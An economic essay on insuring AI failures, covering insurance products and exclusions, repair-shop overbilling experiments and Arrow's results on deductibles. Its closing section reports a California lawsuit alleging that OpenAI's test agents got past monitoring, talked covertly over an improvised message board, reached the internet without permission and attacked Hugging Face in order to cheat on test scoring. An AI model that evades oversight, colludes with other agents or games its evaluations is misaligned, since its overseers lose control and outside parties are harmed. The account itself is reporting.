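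*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reported that the insurer Mosaic would offer up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover through aiSure. Mosaic and its customer write a performance threshold into each policy. Examples of thresholds in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* include valuing properties within 10 per cent of the sale price, detecting 95 per cent of manufacturing defects and identifying 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions.

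The insurers examine the system before they offer cover. Munich Re looks at how the vendor develops, updates and monitors the model, and checks for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's record to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. Mosaic also needs past data showing how predictions compared with outcomes. The customer can then rely on the insurer's judgement of the system, and on a payout from the insurer if that judgement is wrong.

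Arrow saw that it is hard to tell avoidable losses from unavoidable ones. A performance threshold reduces this difficulty because good and bad luck largely cancel out over thousands of cases. Munich Re uses another approach for a bank that wants AI to replace its property valuers. It covers the loss if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made.

Armilla AI sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer* (2025), the cover applies when an AI system fails to perform as intended, such as by making critical errors or inventing facts. In January 2026, Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation and said the risks covered include wrong decisions by AI agents and damage to other people's property. Each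 policy includes an independent certification of the system. Chaucer, one of the underwriters, also offers a package combining this cover with a separate $10 million for cyber losses. Armilla's policy mainly pays for claims and investigations against the insured company, so it is closer to ordinary liability insurance than to payment by results.

These accounts come largely from companies selling the insurance. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that there is already claims experience with this kind of product, but the article gives no figures for policies sold or claims paid.

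### Why rare, severe failures are harder to insure

Munich Re describes its *aiSure* cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events". Frequent errors give an insurer plenty of evidence. If a fraud detector caught 98 per cent of 10,000 known frauds, its true detection rate is almost certainly within half a percentage point of that, provided future frauds resemble past ones.

The probability of failure in the example of the 100 deployers is much harder to estimate. An insurer would need to see all 100 operate for about three years without a failure before it could be 95 per cent confident that each deployer's yearly risk was below 1 per cent. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

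A flaw in a shared model can also affect many customers at once. Munich Re notes that an AI system keeps making the same mistake until someone finds and fixes it. If the 100 deployers' failures are independent, the chance of more than six in a year is below 1 per cent, so an insurer would seldom pay more than $30 million. If a single flaw causes all 100 failures together, the average yearly loss is still $10 million, but it comes as a single $500 million loss about once in 50 years. Arrow's case for insurance relies on pooling many independent risks, and failures with a shared cause are not independent.

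Some dangers are also hard to express as a performance threshold. A fraud detector can be highly accurate and still give an attacker a way to reach customers' bank details. The victims of misuse may have no contract with anyone involved, so a guarantee to the deployer would not compensate them.

### Can developers price the risk?

A developer might defend its cap by arguing that nobody can yet price these risks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this reason in its contracts, although customers who accept Anthropic's terms agree that the limits are "an essential basis of the bargain". A contributor to Insurance Thought Leadership, an industry publication, mentions sceptics who think insurers cannot price AI liability at all, but does not go that far.

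The defence is reasonable for rare, severe harm. A developer that supplies thousands of businesses cannot foresee every use of its model, and each deployer decides how closely to supervise the model. Full compensation would also create moral hazard, as complete medical insurance does, because deployers would have less reason to take care.

However, uncertainty about AI cannot fully explain the contracts. ConductAtlas finds clauses of the same broad type at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, and its examples include the retailer Target. OpenAI and Anthropic accept uncapped liability for intellectual-property claims, even though the cost of those claims is also hard to predict. They may be more comfortable with that risk because they choose the training data, but they also choose how thoroughly to test their models.

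A developer that cannot price a full guarantee could offer a partial one. In the example, a promise to pay up to $1 million for each failure would be enough to make the tests worthwhile. If all 100 deployers suffered a failure at once, the developer could owe $100 million, five times its yearly revenue from them, so it would probably also need a cap on its total payments.

The new insurance products support Lees and Rice's reply to Arrow that markets for new risks take time to develop. So far, these products are best suited to errors that an insurer can count, and some insurers are excluding AI from general liability policies. If a severe failure costs a deployer more than its contract and insurance will pay, the deployer bears the rest, even though the developer usually knows more about the model and can test it better.

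## Computer repairs paid for by insurers: a field experiment

Insurance can also change the behavior of sellers such as Arrow's physician, who earns money from treatments that only the physician certifies as necessary. The effect on medical bills is hard to measure, because insured patients may be sicker than others or may ask for more treatment. Computer repair is easier to study, since researchers can break every machine in the same way and know what repair it needs.

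Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter ran this experiment in Austria and published it in 2016. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) describe it in a survey of research on credence goods. The researchers bought identical refurbished computers and tampered with one of the two memory modules in each, so that the computer would not start and showed an error message that any competent technician should have recognised. Undercover customers took the machines to 61 shops, about a quarter of the computer repair shops in the country. At the end of the conversation, each customer said either that they needed a bill or that they needed a bill for their insurance. The researchers randomly chose which version each shop heard.

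The average bill was about €70 when the customer did not mention insurance and about €129 when the customer did. These averages cover 58 shops, because three others said the computer could not be repaired. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) reported that the few shops that recommended a new machine were evenly distributed between the two groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

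The university's IT department inspected the computers afterwards, and the researchers compared its findings with the bills. About €40 of the €59 difference was for labour, as shops charged insured customers for roughly half an hour more on average. The rest was for unnecessary repairs, which shops carried out only for customers who had mentioned insurance. These repairs could push a bill above €200 but added less than €20 to the average, so only a minority of shops can have done them.

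Nobody watched the technicians at work, so the finding about labour is partly inferred. Replacing a memory module takes 10 to 15 minutes, and most shops charge by the half hour. A shop could therefore have run some extra checks without charging more, and the researchers thought it unlikely that longer testing explained the bills. They are probably right, but a customer or insurer who saw only the bill could not have known that.

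### Why sellers charge more when someone else pays

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) named this effect in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*. When someone else pays, the buyer has little reason to question the bill. The seller expects this and so does more work than necessary or charges for work not done, even if the buyer asks for nothing extra.

Ordinary moral hazard comes from the buyer. An insured owner might take less care of a laptop, or ask the shop to replace a slow part during a repair. The Austrian experiment ruled out both, because the researchers planted the fault and gave the customers a script. It also ruled out adverse selection, since customers with worse computers could not choose to be insured.

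The two kinds of moral hazard waste money differently. Pauly's insured patient gets at least some benefit from an extra visit to the doctor, while a customer gets nothing when the insurer pays for half an hour of work that was never done. Making customers pay part of the bill discourages them from asking for needless work, but it is less effective against overbilling by a seller whose hours they cannot check.

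A seller might also do more for insured buyers out of kindness. A doctor could prescribe a better and more expensive drug because the patient won't have to pay for it. Kerschbamer and Sutter cite a 2014 experiment by the economist Lu that tested this explanation. Doctors who expected a share of what the patient spent on drugs wrote prescriptions 43 per cent more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Insurance did not affect what doctors prescribed when they expected the patient to buy the drugs elsewhere, although it should have if kindness were the reason.

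In a follow-up survey by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, repair shops mainly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about costs. This is what second-degree moral hazard predicts. But people explaining dishonesty in their own trade may prefer an answer that partly blames the customer.

Balafoutas and colleagues found a similar effect in taxis in Athens. Their assistants took 256 rides, told every driver that they were not from the city, and asked for a receipt. On half the rides they added that their employer would reimburse them. Drivers overcharged 35.2 per cent of these passengers and 22.7 per cent of the others, mostly by adding bogus surcharges. The increase was mainly among male passengers, which the theory does not predict. A later version of the study, with 400 rides, also found more overcharging when passengers mentioned reimbursement.

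Drivers did not take reimbursed passengers on longer detours than other passengers. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that a detour wastes the passenger's time even if the employer pays the fare, so the passenger is more likely to object. They could not rule out that drivers felt less guilty about cheating a company than a person.

### When the seller is also unsure

The repair shops could identify the fault with certainty, but an AI developer often cannot predict how its own model will behave, and its safety tests can produce wrong results. The closest experiment to this situation is by Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, who set out a model in *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) and tested it on 576 students in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (2023).

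Each buyer has a 40 per cent chance of a major problem and otherwise has a minor one. A large repair fixes either problem and costs the seller 60. A small repair fixes only the minor problem and costs the seller 20. The buyer gains 150 if the repair works. If it fails, the seller pays the buyer 50 in compensation. The small repair sells for 60, and the large one for 80, 100 or 120, depending on the round.

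Each seller received a diagnosis before choosing a repair. The diagnosis was always right for some sellers and right 70 per cent of the time for others. The remaining sellers chose its accuracy, paying nothing for a diagnosis no better than a coin toss and up to 10 for certainty. In half of the 24 rounds buyers had insurance, which meant they paid a premium of 80 and nothing for the repair itself.

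Suppose the large repair sells for 100, so the seller earns 40 on either repair. A seller who follows a diagnosis that is right 70 per cent of the time gives a small repair to a buyer with the major problem in 12 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.3). Compensation costs this seller an average of 6. A selfish seller avoids this cost by selling everyone the large repair.

A seller who cares about the buyer has a reason to follow the diagnosis if the buyer is uninsured. The buyer then gets the cheaper repair 54 per cent of the time, which saves 21.6 on average. In 12 per cent of cases the problem remains, and the buyer loses 150 but receives 50, which is a loss of 12 when averaged over all cases. Following the diagnosis therefore leaves the buyer 9.6 better off on average. Insurance removes the buyer's saving but not the loss, so even a kind seller prefers the large repair. A seller who intends to sell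 the large repair regardless has no reason to pay for an accurate diagnosis.

With the parameter values used in the experiment, the model predicts that insurance makes sellers spend less on diagnosis and follow it less often, while making buyers more willing to trade. The results matched these predictions.

| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers following a diagnosis of fixed accuracy | 75.9% | 71.5% |
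| Sellers spending nothing on accuracy, when they could choose it | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Buyers willing to trade | 87–89% | 98% |

The effects on sellers were small. Average spending on accuracy fell from about 4.0 to 3.7, below the 10 per seller that would have maximized total profits. Insurance still left buyers and sellers better off overall, because the gains from additional trades exceeded the losses from poorer choices of repair. More generous sellers spent more on accuracy, at least by one of two measures of generosity, but they were not significantly more likely to follow a diagnosis of fixed accuracy.

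A seller who ignores an unreliable diagnosis may do little harm. Following the 70 per cent diagnosis produces a total gain of 92, compared with 88.4 from giving everyone the large repair. Ignoring an accurate diagnosis, or failing to buy one, wastes more. Balafoutas and colleagues limit their finding about spending on diagnosis to settings where insurance does not cover the diagnosis. If an insurer paid a testing firm for each test, the firm might run too many.

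### Where this could happen in AI assurance

Companies may hire specialists to test an AI system or prepare compliance documents because an insurer or regulator requires it. A specialist that charges by the day earns more by doing more, and the insurer or regulator may not know how much work was necessary. But second-degree moral hazard also requires the customer to have little reason to object to the bill. A deployer that has to pay for a test report to get insurance will look for a cheap one. It may even prefer a lenient tester, a problem researchers studied among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The tester could still exploit the deployer's ignorance of what the insurer requires, but that would be ordinary overtreatment or overcharging.

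Insurers are more likely to pay for expert work after an accident. If a liability policy such as Armilla's also covers technical experts, the insured company may welcome every extra test that could help its defence, and the experts may expect the insurer to pay. The insurer could agree a fixed fee in advance, but the experts would then gain by doing less work.

Something similar could happen inside a large company, where a compliance manager orders tests with the employer's money. The taxi experiment suggests the testing firm would be more likely to inflate its bill than to prolong its work, because the manager would notice a delayed product launch. Records of test runs could expose billing for work that nobody did, but the manager couldn't tell from them whether another thousand tests were worth running, especially if the testing firm itself was unsure which dangers to look for.

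These are inferences from other markets. Nobody appears to have published a comparable field experiment on AI assurance. Researchers could run one by giving the same flawed AI system to several testing firms and telling half of them that an insurer would pay.

The repair experiment does not directly describe a developer that does too little safety work. Customers generally pay for the AI system and not for each safety test, so the developer saves money by leaving tests out. Changing the laboratory numbers in a way the experiment did not test can illustrate this incentive. Suppose the large repair sells for 80, so the seller earns 20 on it and 40 on the small one, and compensation for a failed repair is only 5. Selling everyone the small repair earns an average of 38, while following a free and perfect diagnosis earns 32. A selfish seller would ignore the diagnosis, and 40 per cent of buyers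 would still have their problem. Following the diagnosis becomes more profitable only if compensation exceeds 20. Capping a developer's liability can similarly make it profitable to ignore a warning.

An earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, also described in the 2017 survey, did allow sellers to provide too little. When sellers were free to provide and charge what they liked, buyers and sellers achieved 18 per cent of the possible gains from trade. The figure was no higher, at 16 per cent, when buyers could verify which service they had received. It rose to 84 per cent when the rules required sellers to solve the buyer's problem. That requirement is stronger than compensation after a failure, and much stronger than a developer's capped liability. Without such a requirement, competition lowered prices but increased the share of cases in which sellers provided too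 little from 53 to 73 per cent.

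## Insurers withdrawing cover for AI losses, 2025–2026

The Austrian repair shops charged more when they expected an insurer to pay. In 2025 and 2026, many American insurers prepared to stop covering losses that involve AI.

Businesses commonly hold general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or, for example, defame a competitor. Older policies do not mention AI, so they generally cover losses involving it by default, which insurers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber insurance.

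### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of three forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

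The words "arising out of" may make an exclusion very broad. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that if a builder uses AI only for a single estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, Berkley's wording bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation could be enough. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that Berkley applied "Absolute AI Exclusions" to policies that cover company directors, professional errors and breaches of fiduciary duty.

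American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators. In November 2025, TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were seeking approval to limit AI claims. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed by April 2026. That month, the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026.

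It is harder to tell how many businesses have lost cover. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These are records of regulatory filings, and one filing may affect many policies or none. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

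By late 2026, insurers differed in how they treated AI losses. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. In November, Lucas (2026) described in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* how exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional errors policies. Verisk was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, while the insurer CFC had added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

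Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They conclude that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, covering some, excluding others and leaving it unclear whether many are covered. Their evidence consists largely of insurers' public descriptions of their cover, which do not show what insurers would pay.

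### What insurers know about their clients' AI

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, suggest why AI is hard to insure. Their study for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applies nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk, and the other four concern premiums, limits on cover, public policy and the law.

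Generative AI does worst on three of the five actuarial criteria. The first is the largest possible loss, which could exceed what insurers can pay. The second is the average loss, which may also be high and is hard to estimate from so few past claims. CSIS illustrates the range of possible losses with a chatbot's error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and a $110 million defamation claim against Google, though the second amount is only a claim so far. The third is asymmetric information, because clients know more than insurers about the AI they use and how carefully they manage it.

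One list in the CSIS paper includes the frequency of losses instead of their average size. In its full report, the Geneva Association treats frequency as a milder difficulty because it expects AI failures to become common enough in the medium term to estimate how often they occur. It acknowledges that its ratings are subjective.

The study included a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. Those whose companies had already suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance. Jia and colleagues see this as a hint of adverse selection. But a careful company may also want insurance after a failure, because it has learned how much the next one could cost.

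Insurers say they know little about their clients' use of AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in mid-2025 and received 144 responses, 94 per cent of them from underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept. Many found the questions difficult, which the association attributes to insurers being "remote to insureds' use of AI". Insurers often don't know whether a client uses AI, and they collect little information about it when they sell a policy.

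The same underwriters were fairly confident in their clients, rating their management of AI risks as inadequate in only 18 per cent of responses. In a scenario where professionals give bad advice because of an AI error, 89 per cent thought existing risk management adequate, even though a third did not know whether clients tested their AI properly. These percentages are imprecise because no scenario drew more than 19 responses, and they reflect opinions about things that most underwriters had not observed.

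This confidence makes it harder to attribute the exclusions to asymmetric information alone. Underwriters who expect clients to behave well might still fear lawsuits, or a single fault that affects thousands of clients. CSIS cites data from the insurance firm Testudo showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Insurers may also want to sell AI cover separately, as they did with cyber insurance. Lam argues that exclusions can keep a market open, because an underwriter who cannot exclude one uncertain risk might refuse to insure the business at all.

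### Too little care instead of too much treatment

A liability insurer pays after someone has suffered harm, so the client may take too little care to prevent it. This is closer to Arrow's example of a householder who has fire insurance and grows careless than to the problem he emphasised in medicine, where a physician may provide too much of a service because the health insurer pays for it.

The health insurers Arrow described could not tell whether a treatment was necessary, but they paid for it and then tried to control the cost. Many liability insurers that could not see how clients used AI instead sought the right to exclude AI losses from cover.

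Arrow analysed a middle course, in which insurer and client share the loss. He proves two results about how best to share it in his appendix. Let X be the size of a loss and I(X) the amount the insurer pays.

The first result applies when the insurer charges more than its average payout, for example to cover its running costs, but charges the same for any two policies with the same average payout. A buyer who dislikes risk should then choose a deductible D, bearing losses up to that amount and leaving the insurer to pay everything above it:

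I(X) = max(0, X − D)

Suppose a company faces a loss of either $200,000 or $1 million, with equal probability. A policy that pays half of any loss leaves the company with $100,000 or $500,000 to pay. A policy with a $400,000 deductible has the same average payout but leaves the company with $200,000 or $400,000 to pay. The deductible policy gives less protection against the small loss, which the company can more easily afford, and more against the large one.

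The second result, which Arrow credits to the economist Karl Borch, applies when the insurer dislikes risk as well and has no costs beyond the losses it covers. The two sides should then split every additional dollar of loss:

0 < dI/dX < 1

Here dI/dX is the insurer's share of the additional dollar of loss. Sharing losses this way is called coinsurance. The more risk-averse the insurer is relative to the client, the smaller its share should be.

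Both proofs assume that the probability of a loss is fixed, so neither is about encouraging care. If the client can make a loss less likely, bearing part of the cost also gives it a reason to do so. Suppose an AI failure would cost a deployer $2 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. A precaution costing $40,000 a year would reduce the chance to 2 per cent. This would cut average losses by $60,000 a year, which is more than the precaution costs, so it is worth taking.

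The deployer in this example cares only about its average costs, and the insurer cannot see whether it takes the precaution. With a deductible of D, the precaution saves the deployer 3 per cent of D. It is therefore worthwhile for the deployer only if

0.03 × D ≥ $40,000

which means a deductible of at least $1.33 million. The table assumes that premiums equal the insurer's average payout.

| Insurance | Does the deployer take the precaution? | Average yearly cost to the deployer | What the deployer bears if the AI fails |
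|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $80,000 | $2 million |
| Full cover, no checks | No | $100,000 | Nothing |
| $500,000 deductible, no checks | No | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $1.33 million deductible, no checks | Yes | $80,000 | $1.33 million |
| Full cover, insurer checks the precaution | Yes | $80,000 | Nothing |

A deployer that dislikes risk might take the precaution with a somewhat smaller deductible, but it would still bear much of the loss it wanted to insure. The $500,000 deductible in the table leaves the deployer with more risk than full cover would, without making it more careful. Checking is the better solution if it costs less than $20,000 a year, because the deployer can then have full cover and still pay less than it would without checks.

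An exclusion puts the deployer in the first row of the table, where it has no protection but has a reason to take the precaution. Withdrawing cover can therefore make AI use safer. This depends partly on the deployer having enough to lose, because a company with assets of less than $1.33 million would save less than $40,000 by taking the precaution. If such a company causes a $2 million loss, it will also be unable to pay its victims in full.

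The deployer must also know that it is uninsured. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 per cent of companies with over 50 employees believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Many may have been right, because the survey took place in early 2025, before the standard exclusions appeared. A company that still believes this after its insurer adds an exclusion bears the whole loss but sees no reason to prevent it.

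If only the developer can take the precaution, for instance by removing a flaw from the model, a deductible on the deployer will not lead the developer to take it. A higher deductible moves more of the loss from the insurer to the deployer, and the chance of failure stays at 5 per cent. The insurer could try to recover its payment from the developer, but the developer's standard contract limits its liability to about a year's fees.

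### One fault, many claims

Even a weak link between clients' losses, such as a shared AI model can create, greatly reduces the benefit of pooling. Let s be the standard deviation of one client's yearly loss, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average. Let n be the number of clients and r the correlation between any two clients' losses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always occur together. The standard deviation of the average loss per client is then

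s × √((1 − r)/n + r)

For a deployer that takes the precaution in the example, the average yearly loss is $40,000 and s is $280,000. If the insurer has 1,000 such clients and their losses are unrelated, the formula gives about $9,000 per client, so the insurer can predict its costs fairly well. If the correlation is only 0.1, the formula gives about $89,000, whether the insurer has 1,000 clients or a million. Beyond a certain point, extra clients bring in more premiums but don't make the average loss more predictable, so the insurer needs reserves that grow in proportion to its business.

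Arrow acknowledged that epidemics and similar events could make medical risks interdependent. He thought a premium perhaps slightly above the average loss would compensate insurers. That is plausible when the risks are weakly connected, but the risk of a fault in a widely used model could require a much higher premium.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. He calls this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues think the clearest new problem AI poses for insurance is that so many companies rely on a few models. They regard many other AI losses as familiar losses with a new cause.

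Nobody yet knows how strongly AI losses are correlated. Deployers use the same model for different tasks and supervise it to different degrees, so a fault that ruins one company's product may be harmless in another's. Past claims offer little evidence so far. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, told investors in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle opposes broad exclusions and wants insurers to study how the risks add up before imposing any. Marsh makes its money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available.

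In Arrow's first result, the ideal policy leaves small losses with the client and covers the largest in full. The AI cover that insurers do offer is almost the reverse. Specialist policies are capped at $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS, and the client bears any loss above that. Arrow's proofs leave out the obvious reason for such caps, which is that an insurer has limited capital and could go bankrupt.

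Developers face the same shortage. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks through Aon. Kalinich said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. This could preserve the developer's incentive to take care, because the group still bears its own losses unless it passes some of them to outside insurers. But a captive gives no outsider a financial reason to examine the company's safety work. It also doesn't help with harm the developer isn't liable for, or with losses larger than the developer could pay.

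### Compulsory insurance and state backstops

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed that governments require AI companies to hold liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. He argues that this would make developers pay for the risks they create and lead insurers to examine those risks closely. Compulsory cover would help in the earlier example because it applies to the developer, which may be the only party able to take the precaution, and guarantees victims some money even if the developer goes bankrupt.

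A legal duty to buy insurance would not necessarily make an AI developer more careful. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken a precaution, it must charge the same premium either way, and full cover then removes the developer's reason to take the precaution. The duty does not give the insurer any new information. It also does not make a correlated risk easier to pool, so insurers might refuse to sell the compulsory policy or charge too little for it.

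The main evidence on whether insurers would check properly comes from cyber insurance, and experts disagree about what it shows. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that cyber insurers improved security by questioning applicants about their safeguards and rewarding good ones with lower premiums. It recommends that insurers treat AI the same way instead of excluding it. Some are moving in this direction; underwriters at Beazley, for example, now ask clients how they govern AI before agreeing to cover them.

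Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff were much less favourable in a 2025 study that CSIS describes. They found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. The insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and may even have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments.

The essay shows what a questionnaire could achieve, but Schwarcz and Wolff's findings are better evidence of what insurers will do when strict checks might drive customers away. Compulsory insurance could add to the pressure on insurers to relax their checks, since a developer that must buy cover has a strong incentive to look for the least demanding insurer. A regulator would probably have to set minimum standards for the checks as well as for the amount of cover.

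Governments have also stepped in where private insurers would not bear the largest losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did so for American nuclear power. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after bombings in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, and the United States introduced a similar scheme after the attacks of September 2001. These schemes fit Arrow's view that the government should provide insurance where no market for it has emerged. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a scheme for catastrophic AI losses, with private insurers paying first.

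CSIS acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator. An AI model may be part of millions of business processes, so officials would find it much harder to decide which losses belonged to a single event and who should pay the first part.

A government backstop also weakens the insurer's reason to check whether developers are careful. Suppose the government pays all losses above $100 million, and a developer could take a precaution that cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution would save $10 million a year on average, but the insurer would gain only $1 million of that. The insurer would not pay for a $2 million inspection to secure the precaution, although the inspection would be well worth the money to society. The government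 could charge careful developers less for the backstop, but it would have to find out which ones were careful.

Lees and Rice replied to Arrow that a permanent public institution is a poor answer to a temporary gap, and their objection is also relevant to a backstop for AI losses. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a mainstream product, and specialist AI policies have already appeared. Time could solve the shortage of claims data, but failures in a shared model will remain correlated, so the case for a backstop is stronger for the largest losses than for ordinary ones.

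Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. CSIS also proposes a national incident database. Such records would help insurers estimate how often AI fails and how much each failure costs. They would be much less useful for checking whether a particular developer had taken a particular precaution. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to do that checking.

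## California's 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's safety statements

A state can demand records that customers and insurers have no right to see, and it can punish a developer for a false safety assurance. California is trying to do both. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models and endangered people outside the company. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

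The dispute concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Who knew about the break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

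According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's security alerts on 19 July led to an investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. California instead says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both versions Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but in OpenAI's version the company eventually found out who was behind it through its own security monitoring.

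An OpenAI team had seen part of the problem much earlier, in late May, when it noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents taking a cybersecurity test had communicated with one another when they should have been working separately, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. This is good evidence that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the investigators did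 not examine whether OpenAI had described its precautions truthfully.

### The disputed statements

California opens its complaint by paraphrasing OpenAI's assurances and explaining why it considers them misleading. The right-hand column below comes from OpenAI's August account, published before the lawsuit.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges | What OpenAI said in August |
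|---|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped | Staff saw some signs in May, and early signals should have led to a faster response |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not follow its own policies on monitoring | It monitored many training runs, but those monitors did not cover these tests |
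| It tested models in secure environments | The environment was "flawed and exploitable" | It had checked the environment, but agents found flaws that were previously unknown |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out safeguards during testing | It used fewer safeguards so that it could measure what the models were able to do |

The monitoring allegation looks the strongest because OpenAI concedes the central fact. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, identifies the policy in question as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks. California says the framework called for continuous monitoring and that OpenAI failed to implement it.

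OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim helps California argue that OpenAI could have prevented the harm. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's monitoring in July would have caught, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The allegation about secure environments is harder to judge. OpenAI can argue that nobody could have guarded against unknown flaws, but California replies that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were good at finding such flaws. The exact wording of each assurance will matter too. OpenAI may have kept its word if it promised to monitor its most important training runs, but not if it promised to monitor every test.

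OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about the rest of the industry. Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits had named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But other developers' failures would not make OpenAI's assurances true. In his statement, Pusateri defends what the company has done since July and does not address whether its earlier statements were accurate.

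### What the regulator could learn

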